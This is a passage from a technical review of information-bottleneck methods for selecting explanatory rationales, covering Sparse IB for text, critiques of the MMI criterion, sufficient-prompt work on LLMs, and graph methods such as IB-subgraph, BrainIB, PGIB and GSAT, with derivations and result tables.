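Paranjape and colleagues fixed β at 1. With the loss as printed, a decisive mask is then never worth its price on a yes-or-no task, because a perfect prediction lowers the cross-entropy by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when the two answers are equally common. Suppose that one sentence settles the answer and the other nine are irrelevant. If the selector keeps the crucial sentence with probability θ, the expected cross-entropy is (1 − θ) ln 2. Adding the penalty and setting the derivative to zero gives

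θ/(1 − θ) = 2^(1/β) × π/(1 − π).

For π = 0.2 and β = 1 the best θ is one third. The ideal selector would therefore withhold the crucial sentence from the predictor in two training draws out of three. At β = 0.1 the best θ is 0.996. (If the code averages the penalty over the ten sentences instead of adding it up, that amounts to β = 0.1, and the difficulty goes away.)

At test time, Sparse IB uses the keep-probabilities only to rank the sentences. It selects the top π share, two out of ten here, and a sentence at 0.33 still ranks above nine at 0.2. This may be why Paranjape and colleagues found the method not very sensitive to β. Sparse IB also selects the same share of sentences from every text, whether the evidence is one line or half a page.

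They compared the share requested with the share the selector sampled. Their main baseline, Sparse Norm-C, charges a price per sentence only above the requested share, so nothing pulls it back up once it falls below. Sparse IB came much closer to the request:

| Data set | Requested share | Norm-C | Sparse IB | Sparse IB, spread in sentences | Spread of random draws at rate π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
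| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Movies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.02 | 2.94 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

Sparse IB's spread is larger than Norm-C's and very close to √(nπ(1 − π)), given in the last column. This is the standard deviation for a selector that keeps each of n sentences with probability π regardless of content, where n is the maximum number of sentences for the data set. (The paper calls its figures variances, but they are in sentences, the unit of a standard deviation.) Paranjape and colleagues read the larger spread as a sign that Sparse IB adapts the length to each text, but selection that ignores content could also explain it. The close match doesn't rule out their reading, because a decisive selector could produce the same spread by varying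 the length from text to text. But we would expect such a match if the keep-probabilities had stayed near π, and in that case Sparse IB would deserve little credit for hitting the requested share.

### The surprisal term

The penalty above depends only on the mask, and the derivation in the paper's appendix shows where the content went. A prior on the selection has to say how probable each sentence is, as well as how probable it is that a sentence appears at all. Let the prior leave position j blank with probability 1 − π, and otherwise draw a sentence s with its own frequency p(s). The selector leaves the position blank with probability 1 − θⱼ and otherwise shows the actual sentence xⱼ. The divergence between the two is

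(1 − θⱼ) ln[(1 − θⱼ)/(1 − π)] + θⱼ ln[θⱼ/(π p(xⱼ))] = KL(θⱼ‖π) + θⱼ × [−ln p(xⱼ)].

The leftover term is the keep-probability θⱼ times the sentence's surprisal, which is its information content. The appendix derives the same term, written with p(x), and then replaces its average with πH(X), a constant that training can ignore. This replacement assumes that θⱼ and the surprisal are uncorrelated, which Paranjape and colleagues state, and that θⱼ averages exactly π.

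The average keep-probability is close to π in the paper's experiments, but the assumption that keep-probability is uncorrelated with surprisal is much harder to accept. It implies that the amount of information in a sentence doesn't affect whether the selector keeps it. Yet if a short, common sentence and a long, unusual one predict the label equally well, an IB selector should be more likely to keep the short one, which has lower surprisal. Suppose "I loved it" carries 15 bits and a detailed sentence of praise carries 150 (invented figures). At π = 0.2, keeping either sentence with probability 1 adds 1.6 nats to the penalty used in training. With the surprisal term included, the totals would be 12 and 106 nats.

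Sparse IB had to drop the surprisal term because, at β = 1, even a 12-nat penalty would outweigh a sentence's gain of at most 0.69 nats, and the best selection would be empty. Dropping the term makes the method usable at β = 1, but the resulting rationale is minimal at most in its number of sentences, not in bits. The user sets even that number through π, and the method does not check whether fewer sentences would be enough.

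An experiment in the appendix shows that the dropped term strongly affects how many sentences are kept. When Paranjape and colleagues let training choose π without the term, Sparse IB kept 98% of the sentences on Movies and 96% on FEVER. When they restored the term as π times a constant, the shares fell to 45% and 14%, near the hand-tuned values of 40% and 20%. But someone still has to choose the constant, as with the penalty per word.

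### Accuracy and agreement with people

*ERASER* (2019) is a collection of seven language data sets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. It scores agreement with those passages separately from faithfulness, which it estimates by deleting text. Paranjape and colleagues used five of the data sets. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, and in Evidence Inference it is to decide what a clinical trial found. MultiRC and BoolQ test reading comprehension, and Movies consists of film reviews. The scores below are weighted F1 on these tasks, averaged over five runs.

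| Data set | Full text | Norm-C | Sparse IB | Sparse IB, 25% supervision | Human rationales only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

On every dataset, Sparse IB does better than the length penalty (Norm-C), by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse than the full-text model. BeerAdvocate is scored by squared error, where lower is better, and the errors are 0.016 for Sparse IB, 0.018 for Norm-C and 0.015 for the full text. The last column comes from a model that reads only the passages people marked, in both training and testing. It beats the full-text model on all five tasks, so shortening the input need not reduce accuracy if the right passages are kept. Some of its lead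 surely arises because annotators looking for support for a known answer reveal part of that answer through the passages they mark.

Token F1 and IOU F1 measure how well the model's selections agree with human annotations. Token F1 combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model selected). IOU F1 compares whole passages. A selected passage counts as a match if the number of words it shares with a marked passage, divided by the number of words in either, reaches a threshold, here 0.1. This threshold is lenient, since two 20-word passages with only four words in common reach 0.11.

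| Data set | Token F1, whole text | Token F1, random share | Token F1, Norm-C | Token F1, Sparse IB | IOU F1, Norm-C | IOU F1, Sparse IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 33.7 | 20 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| MultiRC | 29.1 | 20 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Movies | 35.1 | 28 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ | 11.8 | 10 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 6.4 | 6 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
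| BeerAdvocate | 38.4 | 22 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 52.3 |

The "random share" column is an estimate and not in the paper. The full-text row seems to treat the whole text as the rationale. If so, its recall is 1, and the share of words that people marked can be calculated from its F1. That share gives a rough estimate of what a random selection at rate π would score. On FEVER and BeerAdvocate, Sparse IB scores more than twice that estimate. On Movies it does no better than chance, and Norm-C does worse. On Evidence Inference, part of the problem is a keyword filter that cuts each article down to one passage before Sparse IB selects sentences. Only 51.8% of those passages contain any text that people marked.

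The methods rank consistently, but on half of these data sets the rationales match human annotations barely better than randomly chosen sentences would. This isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation, because a film review may contain many sentences that reveal its verdict, and annotators mark only some of them.

Paranjape and colleagues also varied π on FEVER. With a larger share of the text, both Sparse IB and Norm-C became more accurate but agreed less with the annotators, whose rationales are short, so the user has to trade accuracy against agreement with people. Sparse IB was more accurate than Norm-C at every setting.

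Annotations help with both. In the semi-supervised version, a quarter of the training examples have human rationales, and the loss rewards the selector for giving high probability to the marked sentences. On FEVER, this raises IOU F1 from 45.5 to 66.6 and brings accuracy within a point of the full-text model. On MultiRC, IOU F1 more than doubles, to 54.4. Further annotations bring diminishing gains. On BoolQ, the semi-supervised version scores 63.4, which is 2.2 points below the full-text model and lower than Sparse IB without annotations, although Paranjape and colleagues say it matches the full-text model. Because the supervised term replaces the KL penalty, these gains show the value of annotation, not of the bottleneck.

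In three errors printed in the paper, the selected sentences make the mistake easy to diagnose, which the predicted label alone would not. One review of *Babe: Pig in the City* opens with praise for the original *Babe*, then calls the sequel more painful than funny. The model selected the praise and predicted "positive". In another case, it accepted the claim that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, apparently because the document mentions forced labour. It also accepted a claim that the Atlanta area is in south Georgia, after reading about the "Southeast region" and "South Florida".

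### Mutual information with the label as a criterion

Sparse IB and the model of Lei and colleagues use different penalties, but both are trained to select the text that best predicts the label. For a fixed length, this is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, under which the best selection Z is the one with the largest I(Z;Y). Wei Liu and co-authors have criticized this criterion on three grounds in a series of papers.

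Their 2024 objection concerns correlations in the data. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its look as well, so a sentence about taste helps to predict the appearance rating, although the reviewer did not base that rating on it. MMI rewards the selector for picking it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, propose to score what remains after removing the selection. Write X₋Z for the remainder. Their criterion maximises

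KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z)).

If the sentences about appearance remain, removing the one about taste should not change the prediction, so the taste sentence scores zero, the same as noise. The argument borrows a causal assumption from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) that the label is independent of everything else in the text once the true causes are known.

The criterion can miss evidence that is repeated. In the example where X₂ is a copy of X₁ and Y equals X₁, X₁ scores zero, like the irrelevant X₃, because X₂ still gives the answer when X₁ is removed. Only the pair scores 1 bit. MMI can instead miss evidence that has to be combined. When Y depends on whether X₁ and X₂ differ, neither bit alone has mutual information with Y, but removing either one makes Y impossible to predict. Which criterion works better therefore depends on whether a text repeats its evidence, as reviews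 mostly do, or spreads it across parts that have to be combined.

The new criterion still did well in the experiments. With about 10% of the words selected, its agreement with human rationales on the palate reviews reached an F1 of 63.5, compared with 52.4 for the standard model. With BERT encoders, it scored 54.6 on the appearance reviews and 55.1 on the aroma reviews, compared with 32.9 and 37.7 for an IB baseline and 25.2 and 32.0 for the length-penalty model. The bottleneck therefore improved modestly on the length penalty. The new criterion's predictor trains on the full text and on the text left after the selection is removed, but never on the selection alone, so the method finds important text without guaranteeing that it is sufficient.

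Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem, diminishing returns, in *Breaking Free from MMI*. In a food review such as "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to determine the label, so a selector that has found one half gains almost nothing from adding the other. To measure the effect, they took the human rationales for aroma reviews and replaced a growing share of the words with random words from the same review. When more than about 60% of the true rationale was present, the predictor's accuracy and loss improved only slowly as the rest was added.

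They suggest training the selector to maximise the norm (the length) of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selection. The idea is that a network produces long vectors for inputs it has learned to use and short ones for inputs it has not. This norm kept growing as the rationale became complete. The F1 scores against human rationales, with about 15% of the words selected, were:

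| Data set | MMI | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination performs best on every data set, which somewhat weakens the claim in the paper's title. Diminishing returns are a defect only if the goal is to recover everything a person would mark. If the goal is a minimal sufficient selection, it is enough to select "The food is very delicious" and stop. Much of the dispute over MMI comes from this difference in aim, since Liu and colleagues want the complete evidence, while the IB is designed to leave out whatever is redundant.

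The third objection is the most serious for a self-explaining model, because it holds even when the data contain no misleading correlations. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a positive beer review for which the standard model selected only a full stop as its rationale. Full stops are equally common in good and bad reviews. But if the selector happens to pick them more often from good reviews, the predictor learns to associate them with the positive label, and training then rewards the selector for continuing to pick them. A pattern can therefore be independent of the label in the data and still depend on it in the text that one selector picks.

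To show how easily a predictor can be misled this way, they trained a selector to pick 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments held little information about sentiment. But the 95% did not carry over to new reviews, which looks more like memorisation than a code between the two networks. The experiment shows only that a predictor will learn from nearly any input it is given.

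Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that searches each review for a fragment the predictor will assign to the wrong class. The predictor then learns to give both classes equal probability on such fragments. The attacks succeeded very often before this training and only about half the time after it. F1 against human rationales rose in all nine beer settings, by up to 9 points, but each of these results comes from a single random seed. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the same group tested the remedy over five seeds at a different selection length and found gains of 0.3 to 1.8 points on four data sets.

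The baseline's score also varies between these papers. On the appearance reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the standard model scores 48.8 in one and 60.0 in another, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

All of these comparisons also take human rationales as the standard, but the passages people mark may not be the ones a model learns from. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested this with a sufficiency-type score that should be low when the human rationale is informative, so low scores should go with correct predictions. The correlation tended to be the reverse for BERT and GPT-Neo, and there was none for ModernBERT.

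### Sufficient prompts for large language models

Large language models produce free text, so there is no label to measure shared information with, and researchers have to decide what counts as the same output. The loosest standard is equal quality. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that responses often stay as good when the model sees only a small part of the earlier conversation. Keeping the model's own past answers in full could make responses worse, because the model tended to rehash them, so less input sometimes gave a better result, as with the human rationales in ERASER. Equal quality is a weaker standard than sufficiency, though, because an equally good response can say something different.

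*Prompt Minimization* (2026) sets the stricter goal of finding the shortest natural-language prompt that preserves a model's output. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) measured how far few-shot prompts, which teach a task through a few worked examples, can be shortened. On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed without changing the content of the output. The average was 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model may need less of the prompt because it can already do the task. If so, the remaining text shows what the model needs to produce the output, which may be only a small part of what it uses when given the whole prompt.

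*CURATOR* (2026) selects evidence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where the passages from one search can contain hundreds of candidate spans. It scores the candidates jointly, passing information between them. Sparse IB's selector also reads the whole text, but it samples each sentence independently.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents the post hoc explainer most similar to the systems above. Given a prompt, a response and one target sentence from that response, it outputs a mask over the prompt's sentences. A surrogate network, trained on the language model's past responses, scores how well a piece of the prompt fits a piece of the response. The selector learns to make the kept sentences fit the target well and the dropped ones fit it badly, with a penalty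 for each sentence kept. In effect, this combines the length penalty of Lei and colleagues with a test of the dropped sentences, and it has no bottleneck term.

When Llama-3.1-8B wrote biographies from lists of facts, the explainer's top sentence was among the best matches of a simple text-matching rule 71% of the time, but among Llama's top choices when asked which facts mattered only 44% of the time. Rezaee and colleagues rightly treat this agreement as a measure of plausibility, not influence, because neither the matching rule nor Llama's answer shows which facts produced what Llama wrote.

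## IB-subgraph: estimating the information in a selected subgraph

Sparse IB penalizes only the mask, so it never has to measure how much information a sentence contains. For graphs, Yu and colleagues tried to measure the information in the selection itself. Their method looks for what they call the IB-subgraph, the part G_sub of a graph G that maximises

I(Y;G_sub) − βI(G;G_sub).

*Interpretable High-order Knowledge Graph Neural Network for Predicting Synthetic Lethality* (2025) applies this objective to gene networks, to find the subgraph around a pair of genes whose joint loss kills a cell. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, use the information bottleneck principle to compress the vectors that a GNN computes for its nodes, so that its predictions are more robust when someone tampers with the graph. They do not select a subgraph as an explanation.

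Graphs are harder to handle than text. The words of a review come in a fixed order, and a model can cut or pad them to a set number of positions. The atoms of a molecule have no order to define such positions, and even 20 atoms have about a million subsets. The variational bound on the compression term needs a prior over everything the selector might output, which here means subgraphs of every size and shape. Yu and colleagues saw no reasonable candidate, so they estimated I(G;G_sub) from samples. They could have used a prior on the mask alone, as in Sparse IB and later in GSAT.

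### Soft assignment of nodes

The selector is a GNN followed by a small network that gives each node i a probability pᵢ of belonging to the subgraph. It doesn't sample a mask. The subgraph's vector is a weighted sum of the GNN's node vectors,

h_sub = Σ pᵢhᵢ,

and the predictor receives only h_sub. Gradients pass through this sum directly, and the probabilities are supposed to settle near 0 or 1 during training.

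The GNN computes each hᵢ on the whole graph before any selection, so the vector of a kept atom also contains information about nearby atoms that the selector drops. An accurate prediction from h_sub therefore does not show that the kept atoms are sufficient on their own. Sparse IB prevents this leakage by masking the dropped sentences in every layer.

### The Donsker–Varadhan estimate

Call a graph and its own subgraph a matched pair, and a graph with the subgraph of an independently drawn graph a random pair. The Donsker–Varadhan formula writes mutual information as the highest value that any function f can reach in

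I(G;G_sub) = max over f of { E_matched[f] − ln E_random[exp f] }.

Yu and colleagues use a neural network for f, called the statistics network, and train it to score matched pairs high and random pairs low. The more a subgraph reveals about its graph, the easier it is to tell matched pairs from random ones.

Suppose there are only two graphs, equally common and with different subgraphs. The true value is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and half of the random pairs match. If f is 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the others, the formula gives 1 − ln[(e + 1)/2] = 0.38 nats. Lowering f for the mismatched pairs brings the result closer to 0.69, but no f can give a result above the true value.

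Any particular f therefore gives a lower bound on the true information. Training has to reduce that information, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee this. The selector can lower the estimate either by removing information or by choosing subgraphs that the current statistics network fails to match to their graphs.

To limit this, training uses two nested loops. The inner loop resets the statistics network and trains it for T steps while the selector stays fixed. The outer loop then updates the selector and predictor once to reduce the prediction loss plus β times the estimate. Yu and colleagues checked the scheme on a toy problem in which X is 1 or −1 and Y is X plus Gaussian noise, a much easier case than a few hundred molecules. With 150 inner steps and 20,000 samples, the estimate and the true information fell together.

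The estimate for a batch of graphs can also be wrong because its second average leaves out all matching pairs. In the two-graph example, a network that scores matches at c and mismatches at 0 therefore gives an estimate of c, which can grow without limit even though the true mutual information is 0.69 nats. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2022) found in *BrainIB* that the estimate was unstable on brain data and sometimes negative, although mutual information cannot be negative.

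### The connectivity loss

If all the probabilities start near one half, the selector may end up putting every node on the same side. Yu and colleagues add a term to prevent this and to favour compact subgraphs:

L_con = ‖Norm(SᵀAS) − I₂‖.

Row i of S contains pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, and A has a 1 for every pair of bonded atoms. The 2 × 2 matrix SᵀAS therefore measures the bonds inside the subgraph, inside the remainder and between the two. Norm scales each row to add up to 1, I₂ is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The loss is low when both sides hold together and few bonds cross between them. For a chain of six atoms it comes to:

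| Assignment | L_con |
|---|---|
| three neighbouring atoms at one end | 0.40 |
| all six atoms at probability 0.5 | 1.00 |
| only the last atom | 1.42 |
| every second atom | 2.00 |

The third row is a problem for chemistry. Molecular graphs usually omit hydrogen, so an -OH at the end of a carbon chain is a single atom. Selecting that atom, or a lone chlorine, gives a higher loss than leaving every atom undecided. The connectivity loss assumes that the evidence forms one compact piece, but this does not follow from the IB.

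### Classification

Yu and colleagues added IB-subgraph to four GNNs and classified each graph from its selected subgraph. MUTAG has 188 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. PROTEINS and DD contain protein structures, labelled by whether they are enzymes, and IMDB-BINARY contains networks of film actors. The table gives percent accuracy without and with IB-subgraph.

| Network | MUTAG | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | DD |
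|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.3 → 77.6 | 71.9 → 74.8 | 70.7 → 72.2 | 72.5 → 76.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.3 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 73.4 | 70.9 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 78.1 |
| GIN | 82.5 → 83.9 | 70.7 → 74.9 | 73.2 → 73.7 | 73.0 → 74.7 |
| GAT | 73.8 → 74.9 | 71.4 → 73.7 | 71.3 → 72.9 | 69.5 → 76.9 |

Accuracy rises in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.4 points. The standard deviations are mostly larger than the gains, but gains in all sixteen would be unlikely by chance. But the gains have not been consistent elsewhere. When Seo, Kim and Park (2023) ran IB-subgraph with GIN in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, it did worse than plain GIN on two of four data sets, by 10 points on one of them.

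### Does the subgraph have the molecule's property?

For the interpretation test, Yu and colleagues used molecules from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds, to test whether the selected subgraph has the same chemical properties as the whole molecule. QED scores how drug-like a molecule is, from 0 to 1. DRD2 is the probability that the molecule acts on a dopamine receptor. HLM-CLint and MLM-CLint estimate, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, how the human and mouse liver break it down. The table gives the average absolute difference in each property between the molecule and the subgraph, using the largest connected piece if the subgraph has several pieces. The attention baselines keep the 50% or 70% of atoms with the highest attention weights.

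| Method | QED | DRD2 | HLM-CLint | MLM-CLint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 50% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Attention, top 70% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.69 |
| IB-subgraph without connectivity loss | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| IB-subgraph without compression term | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| IB-subgraph | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Both added terms help on every property, even though the ablated versions were given several attempts at initialisation because their training was unstable. IB-subgraph's selections are also less fragmented, with 1.08 to 2.29 separate pieces per molecule, compared with 1.94 to 5.16 for the top half of atoms ranked by attention.

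Some of the gaps are large in absolute terms. All the molecules in the QED test score at least 0.85, so with a gap of 0.38, a typical subgraph scores around 0.5. A gap of 0.72 on the logarithmic scale is a factor of about five.

This test also provides little information about the model, because outside software computes the subgraph's property as if it were a whole molecule and the GNN plays no part in the score. A group can raise a molecule's score without having a high score alone, and a GNN that relied on that group would do badly on this test. An explainer that returned the whole molecule would have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the subgraph's size. The training data are also a problem because every QED value is between 0.85 and 1, so a predictor that ignored the molecule and always answered 0.925 would never be wrong by more than 0.075. The prediction term therefore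 gives the selector very little information about which atoms make a molecule drug-like.

### Denoising MUTAG

Yu and colleagues also added 30% more edges to each MUTAG molecule and tested whether IB-subgraph would leave them out. They first converted each molecule to its line graph, in which every edge becomes a node, because IB-subgraph selects nodes.

| Method | Real edges kept | Share of kept edges that are real | Accuracy |
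|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | – | 61.7% |
| DiffPool | – | – | 65.8% |
| Attention, top 50% | 22.6% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Attention, top 70% | 32.4% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| IB-subgraph | 49.3% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

They conclude that IB-subgraph is better at revealing the real structure. It beats the baselines, but none of these methods beats chance. If a molecule gains 30% more edges, 77% of its edges are still real, so a random selection would average 77% real edges, compared with 69.2% for IB-subgraph. The accuracy lead over attention is also less than one molecule on a test set of about 47, and always answering "mutagenic" would score about 66% on MUTAG as a whole. However, the IB objective does not reward keeping a real bond that is irrelevant to the label, so edge recovery is a poor test of it.

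### When the selector is deterministic

Miao and colleagues object to the compression term itself. IB-subgraph's selector involves no randomness, so the graph fully determines the subgraph, H(G_sub|G) is zero, and

I(G;G_sub) = H(G_sub) − H(G_sub|G) = H(G_sub).

The term therefore penalizes variety among the selected subgraphs across the data set. This favours small subgraphs, which come in fewer varieties, even where a large group such as -C₁₀H₉ is the true cause. For example, with ten kinds of atom, a single atom has an entropy of at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If there are also three kinds of bond, a bonded pair can reach 7.4 bits.

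The objection is usually right, but these figures are upper limits. A selector that returns the same large group for half of the molecules and nothing for the rest has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if it returned a single atom instead of the group. The compression term favours common subgraphs, and small ones are usually more common. The exact IB has the same bias, since its compression term in the three-bit example was also the entropy of the kept bits.

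Soft assignment causes a more serious problem, because multiplying a node's vector by 0.01 shrinks its contribution to h_sub without erasing it. As long as h_sub differs from graph to graph, it identifies the graph, and the true information stays at H(G) however low the probabilities go. The estimate can still fall, because the statistics network detects small differences poorly. The selector needs noise to guarantee that it removes information. GSAT adds noise by dropping edges at random and has its own bound on the compression term.

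### Adding noise to the nodes: variational GIB

Yu, Cao and He (2022), in *Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, put the noise in the node vectors. They use the formula of IBA, but a learned selector sets each weight λᵢ, which is 1 with probability pᵢ (node i keeps its vector hᵢ) and 0 otherwise (Gaussian noise replaces it). Training uses a relaxed version of λᵢ. After training, the subgraph consists of the nodes with pᵢ of at least 0.5. For a graph of m nodes, the penalty in nats for each dimension of the summed vector is, up to a constant,

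−½ ln A + A/(2m) + B²/(2m),

with A = Σ(1 − λᵢ)² and B = Σλᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ. A counts the nodes that noise has replaced, and B measures how far the kept nodes shift the sum.

This formula needs no statistics network or inner loop. Training on the QED molecules took 147 seconds, compared with 1,713 for IB-subgraph. The property gaps shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.32 on QED and from 0.72 to 0.69 on MLM-CLint.

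Yu, Cao and He call the penalty an upper bound on the information, but the derivation fails because the variational bound requires the same prior for every input, and the noise takes its mean μ and standard deviation σ from each graph. Suppose the node vectors average 0 in one graph and 10 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. When noise replaces every node vector, the penalty is zero, but the two graphs are still easy to tell apart.

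Keeping nodes also adds little to the penalty. With the constant included, keeping 10 nodes out of 20 adds 0.10 nats plus B²/40, and keeping 19 adds 1.02 nats plus B²/40. Zheng and colleagues observed that the penalty fell almost to zero on brain data, and they object that a subgraph with no information about its graph would be meaningless. They are right that this near-zero value cannot be the information in the subgraph. The graph-specific noise and the small penalty for keeping half the nodes probably both contribute to the low value.

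### Entropy from a similarity matrix: BrainIB

BrainIB, the method of Zheng and colleagues, diagnoses psychiatric disorders from brain scans. Each graph has 116 brain regions as nodes, with edges between regions whose activity is strongly correlated. The selector chooses among these edges.

To measure the compression term, BrainIB takes a batch of N graphs and computes the similarity of every pair of graph vectors, which gives an N × N matrix. It scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, then treats them like probabilities:

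H = log₂(Σλᵢ^α)/(1 − α), with α = 1.01.

This is the matrix-based Rényi entropy, which approaches −Σλᵢ log₂ λᵢ as α approaches 1. For two graphs with identical vectors the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0. For two very different graphs they are both one half, and it is 1 bit. The joint entropy comes from multiplying the matrices for graphs and subgraphs entry by entry, and the information is

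I = H(G_sub) + H(G) − H(G_sub, G).

This estimate requires no training and proved much more stable than the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. However, it depends on how quickly the similarity measure falls off with distance, so it is not strictly an estimate of Shannon information.

The table gives accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. ABIDE contains 528 people with autism and 571 without, and REST-meta-MDD contains 828 people with depression and 776 without.

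| Data set | GCN | GIN | IB-subgraph | BrainIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST-meta-MDD | 60.8% | 65.4% | 57.7% | 70.0% |
| ABIDE | 64.4% | 67.9% | 62.7% | 70.2% |

IB-subgraph uses GCN here and does worse than GCN alone on both data sets. BrainIB is built on GIN, so the fair comparison is with GIN, which it beats by 4.6 and 2.3 points. Some of that gain comes from a different way of pooling the node vectors, which also raised accuracy in an ablation.

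The compression term could have had only a small direct effect on training. Its weight β is 0.001, and with 32 graphs per batch the measured information cannot exceed 5 bits, so the penalty is at most 0.005, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats for a coin-flip classifier. A separate setting, K = 2, keeps one of every two entries in the edge matrix, so K largely determines the subgraph's size. However, Zheng and colleagues found the best accuracy at β = 0.001 among the values they tried, including 0.

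### Prototypes of selected subgraphs: PGIB

PGIB, the method of Seo and colleagues, keeps the noise penalty of variational GIB and the connectivity loss, and adds prototypes. These are learned vectors, initially seven per class, that stand for typical subgraphs. If d is the distance between the selected subgraph's vector and a prototype, their similarity is

log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)],

where ε here is a small constant. A final layer predicts the class from these similarities. During training, PGIB merges prototypes that behave alike and moves each one to the nearest subgraph of a training graph from the same class. The user can then see both the selected part of a molecule and a part of a known molecule that it resembles. But the final layer also receives the subgraph's own vector, so the similarities need not account for the whole prediction.

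Seo and colleagues ran each method below ten times with GIN. NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds tested against lung cancer cells. The PGIB column shows results for the better of two versions.

| Data set | GIN | IB-subgraph | Variational GIB | PGIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 80.5% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| PROTEINS | 70.3% | 75.3% | 73.7% | 77.5% |
| NCI1 | 75.0% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 78.3% |
| DD | 72.0% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 73.7% |

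PGIB is the most accurate on all four, and removing the compression term, the connectivity loss or the merging of prototypes lowers its accuracy. The choice of pooling matters at least as much. These results use max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across the nodes. With sum pooling, the same version of PGIB scores 61.8% on NCI1, no better than variational GIB, and 64.1% on DD. Yu, Cao and He derived the noise penalty only for sum and mean pooling, so most of PGIB's best results come from a setting their derivation doesn't cover. The connectivity loss has a weight of 5 and the noise penalty a weight of 0.0001, which favours compactness over compression. Even so, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a selected subgraph may not match any real functional group.

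## GSAT: selecting edges by learned random dropping

GSAT (graph stochastic attention), by Miao and colleagues, adds the noise that IB-subgraph lacks. Its selector runs a GNN over the whole graph and passes the vectors of each edge's two endpoints to a small network, which outputs a keep-probability p for that edge. Each training pass samples a new mask from these probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The predictor then runs message passing again on the masked graph and predicts the label. The selector and predictor share one GNN and differ only in their last layers.

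The second run prevents the information leak in IB-subgraph, where a kept atom's vector already contained information about its dropped neighbours. But the mask covers only the edges, so an atom that loses all its bonds still reaches the predictor as an isolated carbon or nitrogen. The mask is also soft, so it often weakens an edge without removing it. At the temperature of 1 that Miao and colleagues use, about three quarters of the mask values for an edge with p = 0.7 fall between 0.1 and 0.9.

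### A penalty that pulls towards randomness

GSAT uses the Sparse IB loss, with edges in place of sentences and the prior rate written r, which is 0.7 by default. The table lists the penalty for one edge, KL(p‖r), beside the true information that the masked graph contains about that edge. The information is calculated for an edge that is present in half of all graphs and independent of everything else.

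| Keep-probability | Penalty (nats) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |

As the keep-probability falls, the true information falls to zero, but the penalty falls only until 0.7 and then rises. The penalty for always deleting an edge is over three times the penalty for always keeping it. Training therefore pushes irrelevant edges towards being kept at random, with probability 0.7, rather than being deleted.

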